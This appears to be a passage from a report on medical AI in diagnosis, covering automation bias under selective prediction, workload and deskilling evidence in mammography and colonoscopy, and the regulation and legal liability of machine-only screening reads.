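Some systems use selective prediction, which means they show a clinician the machine's advice only when it is likely to help. A system can learn when to withhold advice in much the same way as it learns when to defer. Most evaluations assume that a clinician who gets no advice on a question answers it as if there were no machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

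The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses. For each case, the clinicians read the history and test results, looked at the chest X-ray, judged how likely each condition was and chose treatments. The treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

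Every clinician handled three cases without a model and then six with one. The model scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant that the patient probably had the condition. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. The other 134 saw some of the scores replaced by a message that the model deferred to them. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message could appear whether or not the model had predicted the condition.

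The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the experiment did not test whether a machine can detect which of its predictions are uncertain. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions from one group and showed them to the other. These included all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, to imitate an imperfect system. The table shows how clinicians treated the conditions those 28 predictions covered.

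| Treatment decisions | No machine | All advice shown | Mostly wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice increased both needless and missed treatment, as expected. Withholding it brought needless treatment back to the level without the machine, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong advice. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left 31 untreated when they worked without the machine and 42 when it withheld its advice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may harm these patients more than needless treatment.

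The increase in false negatives in the study's title is relative to having no machine. Compared with showing clinicians all of the machine's advice, withholding some left missed treatments almost unchanged and prevented many needless ones. A hospital that shows clinicians all the advice might therefore gain by withholding some.

The comparison with unaided work is also weaker than the comparison between the two groups, because clinicians always did the unaided cases first and may have become tired or less careful over the survey, which took about 20 minutes. The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

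Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of a score for a condition to mean that the patient did not have it, despite the check on their understanding. Alternatively, the displayed scores may have drawn attention to those conditions and away from the others. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the machine deferred than when they worked alone, compared with only two points higher among those who had used one. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

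This is a problem for learned deferral rules, because most rely on decisions that experts made without a machine. Suppose a machine has a 58% chance of being right about a condition, and clinicians working alone are right 62% of the time, so the rule defers to them. If clinicians are right only 55% of the time when they know that the machine has deferred, deferring makes a correct decision less likely.

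Screening differs because a machine usually defers a whole mammogram, leaving no other scores to distract the radiologist. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, people saw either all of the machine's output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong advice. But a radiologist may still draw conclusions from the referral itself. If the machine recalls the women with the most suspicious mammograms on its own, the radiologist could reasonably infer that a deferred case is not among the worst. A service should therefore measure its experts' accuracy on deferred cases after the rule is in use, giving them the information they would normally have.

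### Readings saved and hours saved

Researchers usually measure reductions in workload by counting readings. Hovda and colleagues estimated how much of a radiologist's time readings take, using records from all 16 breast centres in Norway in 2024. They allowed one minute for each reading, five minutes for each consensus discussion between two or three radiologists, and an hour for each woman recalled.

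| Task | Radiologist person-years in 2024 | If a machine replaced one of two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Consensus | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Assessing recalled women | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| All screening work | 15.7 | 12.4 |

Halving the readings would cut screening work by about a fifth, but it would save less of the radiologists' total time because they also see women with symptoms. Reading screening mammograms took up 9% of their work, so replacing one reader would save about 4.5%. The actual saving in reading time could be smaller, since the average reading took 41 seconds rather than a minute.

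On these figures, a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would cancel the saving of 3.3 person-years. An increase in arbitration like the 53% in the London study would use up about half of the saving, though Hovda and colleagues deliberately allowed more time for consensus than the roughly two minutes that earlier research had measured. Radiologists, physicists and computer staff also have to spend time installing the software, testing it locally and monitoring it.

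Rule-out removes the examinations that experts read most quickly, so at PRAIM's average reading times, closing 57% of examinations would save only about 43% of the reading time. The saving would shrink further if experts read the remaining cases more slowly because they expect to find more in them.

Saving even a few per cent of radiologists' time would still help in the United Kingdom, where *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) puts the shortage of radiologists at 30%. But the paper also notes that nobody has documented whether radiologists spend the time they save through triage on more complex work. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of using a machine in screening may be the extra cancers it finds.

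### Does skill fade?

The most discussed evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and doctors usually remove them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

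Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648 (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

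Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and concentrated less without it. In a comment quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time.

In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including examinations done without it. The patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for, and the doctors may have worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which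 can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. She also notes that detection was low by American standards, which now set a target of 35%.

The results with the software switched on are another reason to doubt that doctors had merely come to depend on it. They found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, compared with 28.4% before they ever used the software. If dependence were the only cause, their detection rate with the software should have been at least as high as before. A change in patients or pace would explain low rates both with and without the software, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

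The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which often happens when an unusually good period ends. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change.

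A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
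|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors work without the software. The experienced Norwegians also had not benefited from it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, the Norwegian measure would not have detected a similar loss.

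The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a serious decline. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection either, but doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI only in the Polish study.

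Colonoscopy software marks polyps while the doctor looks, so these studies are most relevant to services that show experts the machine's marks. Rule-out could affect skill differently, because radiologists would still search every remaining mammogram and would see more cancers per hour. But they would lose practice with ordinary healthy cases, which they would need again if the service had to switch the machine off.

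### Learning what normal looks like

Trainees have no earlier skill to fall back on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that trainees and other less experienced doctors detect more adenomas with software than without it. It identifies their later performance without the software as the priority question for research. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software did better when they later worked independently than doctors who had trained without it. This is somewhat encouraging, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

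There seems to be no direct research on how trainees learn normal appearances when a machine closes the normal cases. Based on the Norwegian figures, a trainee who read 5,000 unselected mammograms would see about 35 screen-detected cancers. If the machine had first closed every case with a score of 7 or less, 5,000 of the remaining mammograms would include about 115 such cancers and nearly 4,900 mammograms without one. The trainee would get far more practice with cancer and almost as much with women who do not have it.

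However, the mammograms without cancer would be unrepresentative, because the machine would have removed the most ordinary ones. A trainee might learn to recognise harmless findings that look suspicious without learning how much healthy breasts vary. Training would suffer more if the number of readings fell with the workload. The trainee would then read about 1,460 mammograms instead of 5,000. They would see nearly as many cancers, but only about 1,425 cases without cancer.

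A service could give trainees some of the closed cases to read. If it already re-reads a random sample to check the machine, trainees could read the same sample, as long as experts read it too and only the experts' opinions counted towards the audit. Evans and colleagues suggest that services could also test their readers by adding old cases with known outcomes to the ordinary worklist. Trainees would then learn at once whether they had missed a cancer, instead of waiting up to three years for it to appear.

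## Who answers for a case that no expert saw?

An expert who reads a mammogram signs the result, and a woman whose cancer they missed can complain about that reading or sue over it. Under rule-out, software clears some mammograms without an expert reading them, so a woman whose cancer was missed this way has no expert reading to challenge. American mammography law makes this arrangement very difficult, while the European Union's AI law probably permits it. Neither law settles who would have to compensate her.

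### What American regulators have authorised

The FDA classifies diagnostic software by its intended use, and each class leaves a different task to the expert.

| What the machine does | What the expert still does | Authorised example |
|---|---|---|
| Detects: marks suspicious spots | Reads every case and judges the marks | ImageChecker, for mammograms (1998) |
| Characterises: assesses how suspicious a lesion looks | Makes the diagnosis | QuantX, for breast MRI (2017) |
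| Reorders the queue | Reads every case, some sooner than others | CuraRad-ICH, for bleeding in the brain (2020) |
| Diagnoses without an expert | Sees only the patients whom the machine refers | IDx-DR, for diabetic eye disease (2018) |

AGORA's *Medical image analyzer* names mammography in the detection class. Many newer systems, including Transpara, belong to another class that combines detection and characterisation.

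The class of devices that reorder the reading queue comes closest to rule-out, but its regulation expressly excludes that use. According to the regulation, as published on FindLaw, such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and ordinary care remains the default for every case. The device is also not allowed to point to a location on the image. Lunit, which made the machine in ScreenTrustCAD, sells a product of this kind for chest X-rays, and Innolitics quotes a description of it as a "prioritization-only" tool.

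IDx-DR may work without an expert, but only within narrow limits. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the system is intended for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease and who are photographed with one model of camera. The camera restriction guards against the kind of failure that Blum and colleagues found in Switzerland, where the same threshold gave very different results on different equipment.

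The FDA does not appear to have authorised any machine to issue final results for screening mammograms that no human has read. A manufacturer of such a machine could not use the existing radiology classes and would have to persuade the agency to create a new class or grant a full approval. The agency has no objection in principle, since it long ago approved a machine that reports some cervical slides without human review.

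### The physician's name on the report

Authorisation would not be enough, because mammography has its own federal law. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a qualified physician must interpret the images, and the written report must name that physician. A clinic that let software close a case alone would have no interpreting physician to name. Congress or the FDA would have to change the rules before an American clinic could use rule-out, however accurate the software.

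The regulations also require each facility to audit its results every year, overall and for each interpreting physician. To remain qualified, a physician must read at least 960 examinations every two years. In the more cautious San Francisco calculation, a machine would close 36% of examinations. At that rate, a radiologist in a small practice who now reads 1,200 every two years would read only about 770 and would no longer qualify. Legislators who allowed rule-out would have to decide whether to lower the minimum or accept fewer readers, each with more cases.

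### Software that works from text

The FDA will continue to regulate image-reading machines, but some language models that advise doctors may be exempt. The agency issued new guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and must support a health professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

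The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law. A program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results can avoid being classed as a device if a clinician reviews and finalises its output. If the program also analyses a scan, it remains a device. A program meant for an urgent decision also remains a device, because the clinician would probably have too little time to check its reasoning. The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for the limit on urgent decisions.

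According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, the FDA's 2022 guidance expected software to offer more than one recommendation, but the agency will now tolerate a single one if it is the only clinically appropriate option. Cooley also criticises the FDA for citing only one article, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute, to support its concern about automation bias.

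Better evidence now exists, but it raises doubts about the exemption too. In the first Pakistani trial, planted errors misled the physicians despite their training. A clinician who can review a recommendation may rely on it anyway.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats most diagnostic software as high-risk because that category includes medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

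The hospital or screening programme that uses the machine is the "deployer". Under Article 26 it must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who gave radiologists no time to question the machine would struggle to show that they had that support. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Until then the EU's ordinary medical-device rules apply, and a company has already obtained certification under them for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own.

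Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not expressly require an expert to review every case. For remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, it does require two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for diagnosis. A programme could therefore argue that it oversees rule-out by monitoring scores, re-reading samples and stopping the machine when something goes wrong.

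An opponent could reply that the overseer must be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", which is hardly possible if nobody looks at the case. The opponent could also cite data-protection law, which gives people in the EU a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means. A false all-clear for cancer could well count as such a decision. The programme probably has the better reading of Article 14, but only a court can settle either point.

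### The British position on replacing a reader

In the United Kingdom, the National Screening Committee advises ministers on changes of this size. In 2021 it considered replacing one of the two readers and concluded that more work was needed to establish whether AI is safe (*More work to do before we know if AI is safe*, 2021). The review it had commissioned found that 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. Those results are now out of date. In the records that Kelly and colleagues analysed, Google's system was more sensitive than the first reader, though slightly less specific.

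*UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022) stresses that a machine should maintain or improve the programme's specificity, because false alarms, like missed cancers, harm women. In May 2023 the UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers to lead a prospective evaluation, and the EDITH trial is now testing the change. The committee does not appear to have recommended replacing a reader with a machine outside research, and closing cases with no reader would be a much larger step.

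### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees

When an expert does read the case, the machine's output can become evidence against them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed an abnormality in the chest. Depending on their group, they learned that no machine was involved, that the machine had also missed the problem, or that the machine had found it. Some also learned how often the machine made mistakes.

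In the brain-bleed case, 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without a machine, 50% when the machine had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the machine had found it. When both had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third if jurors knew how often the machine's negative results were wrong.

A second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, used the same case to test whether the order of work matters. The machine correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist called it normal. Of 142 jurors told that the radiologist read the scan once, with the machine's result in view, 74.7% sided with the patient. Of 140 told that the radiologist read it before seeing the result and again afterwards, 52.9% did. Penn State describes the first group as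 almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but by these figures it was 41% more likely.

Reading first therefore seems to protect the radiologist more than the patient, because in the Milan experiment it barely changed how often radiologists followed wrong advice. The juror study cannot show whether the benefit comes from forming an independent opinion or from looking twice.

People other than jurors also judge this way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have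 made the same decision. The physicians' opinions matter in Germany because its courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

The most informative comparison is between two doctors who both gave the non-standard dose, one on the machine's advice and one against it. Americans rated the doctor who followed the advice higher (5.16 to 4.74), as did German physicians. Other Germans rated the two almost equally (4.80 and 4.73). The case concerned treatment, so it is only indirect evidence about screening.

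All these participants judged short written cases, without lawyers, testimony or discussion among jurors. Real verdicts may differ, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. But radiologists may respond to what they expect a jury to think, which gives them an incentive to recall women the machine flags. If they dismiss a flag and are wrong, the machine's result counts against them, while a healthy woman they recall is unlikely to sue.

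A radiologist worried about being sued would have reason to recall every woman the machine flagged, because only a dismissed cancer could lead to a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis. The London arbitration study shows how many unnecessary recalls this could cause. Among the flags that its arbiters dismissed, there were about 25 false alarms for every cancer. The radiologist also has an incentive, though a weaker one, to agree when the machine marks a case as normal, because a cancer they both missed looks more forgivable.

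### Who could be liable when nobody read the case

Past practice offers little guidance. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of the law in the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable because a clinician makes the final decision, but that reasoning does not apply when no clinician made the decision. Radiologists also disagree about responsibility. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a machine's harmful result, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

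For an unread case, the answer should depend on what went wrong and who could have prevented it.

| What went wrong | Who is most likely to be liable | What the patient would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The machine gave an obvious cancer a low score, on equipment that its licence covers | Manufacturer | The product was defective |
| New X-ray software lowered the scores and nobody checked the threshold | Hospital, and perhaps the manufacturer if it gave no warning | Reasonable monitoring would have caught the change |
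| The images never reached the machine and the system reported them as normal | Hospital or its software supplier | A competent service would have sent the case to an expert |
| The machine worked as intended, but the cancer fell below the threshold | Programme that chose the threshold | The threshold itself was unreasonable |

The last claim would be the hardest to win. A programme that closes 70% of its cases without an expert reading knows in advance that it will miss some cancers that experts would have found, although it cannot know whose. If it chose the threshold carefully and finds more cancers overall as a result, a court might decide that nobody was at fault. A woman whose cancer was missed would still have lost a reading that could have found it. A fund that compensated such women without proof of fault would treat them more fairly than a lawsuit that most of them would lose.

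Claims against manufacturers may become easier in the EU. A new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software and does not require the patient to prove negligence. She would still have to show a defect, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that the opacity of these systems makes it hard to establish what caused an error. The directive lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases, which should help her.

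A manufacturer can also accept responsibility voluntarily. The company behind IDx-DR has said it takes responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association wants developers of all autonomous systems to do the same. A hospital could make this a condition of purchase, though the manufacturer would reasonably refuse to cover failures caused by the hospital's equipment or software.

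### What patients accept

Most patients surveyed about machine-only reading reject it. Bersu Ozcan and colleagues surveyed 518 women who came for mammograms in Dallas, Texas. About 4% would accept a machine reading alone, while 71% wanted a machine as a second reader. Dutch women in an earlier national survey also opposed reading without a radiologist but were more open to a machine as the second of two readers.

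Surveys of this kind measure first reactions to an unfamiliar idea, and the answers might change if women learned how many cancers each arrangement finds or how long they would wait for a result. Almost all the Swedish women given the choice of joining MASAI agreed, but a radiologist still read every examination in that trial, so its high participation doesn't show that women would accept rule-out. A programme that closed cases without a radiologist reading them would have to tell women so, and should find out beforehand whether some would stop attending.

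### Blame without control

People who want an expert's signature on every case argue that it gives the patient someone to question and a professional body someone to discipline. The best reply is that a signature secures accountability only if the signer had a real chance to disagree. Without that chance, the signer becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone". Much as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers, the nearest human in a badly designed system absorbs the blame and protects its designers.

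Screening could easily produce this result. PRAIM's radiologists spent only seconds on most examinations that the software had tagged as normal, and almost never found a cancer in them. A radiologist doing such work could hardly notice their attention slipping, but would still be responsible for every cancer they missed. The London arbiters had more time but saw no score or explanation for the machine's marks. Rajpurkar told RSNA that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it".

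This argument does not justify removing the expert, because a service could instead give experts more time, show them the machine's error rates and protect them when they disagree with it for good reasons. Removing the expert also does not make anyone else accountable, since a manufacturer may blame the hospital's equipment and the hospital may blame the software. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that independent bodies certify how a system performs within a clinic's actual workflow, which the FDA's review does not fully cover. Such a body could also refuse certification until the manufacturer, hospital and programme had agreed in writing which of them would answer for each kind of failure.
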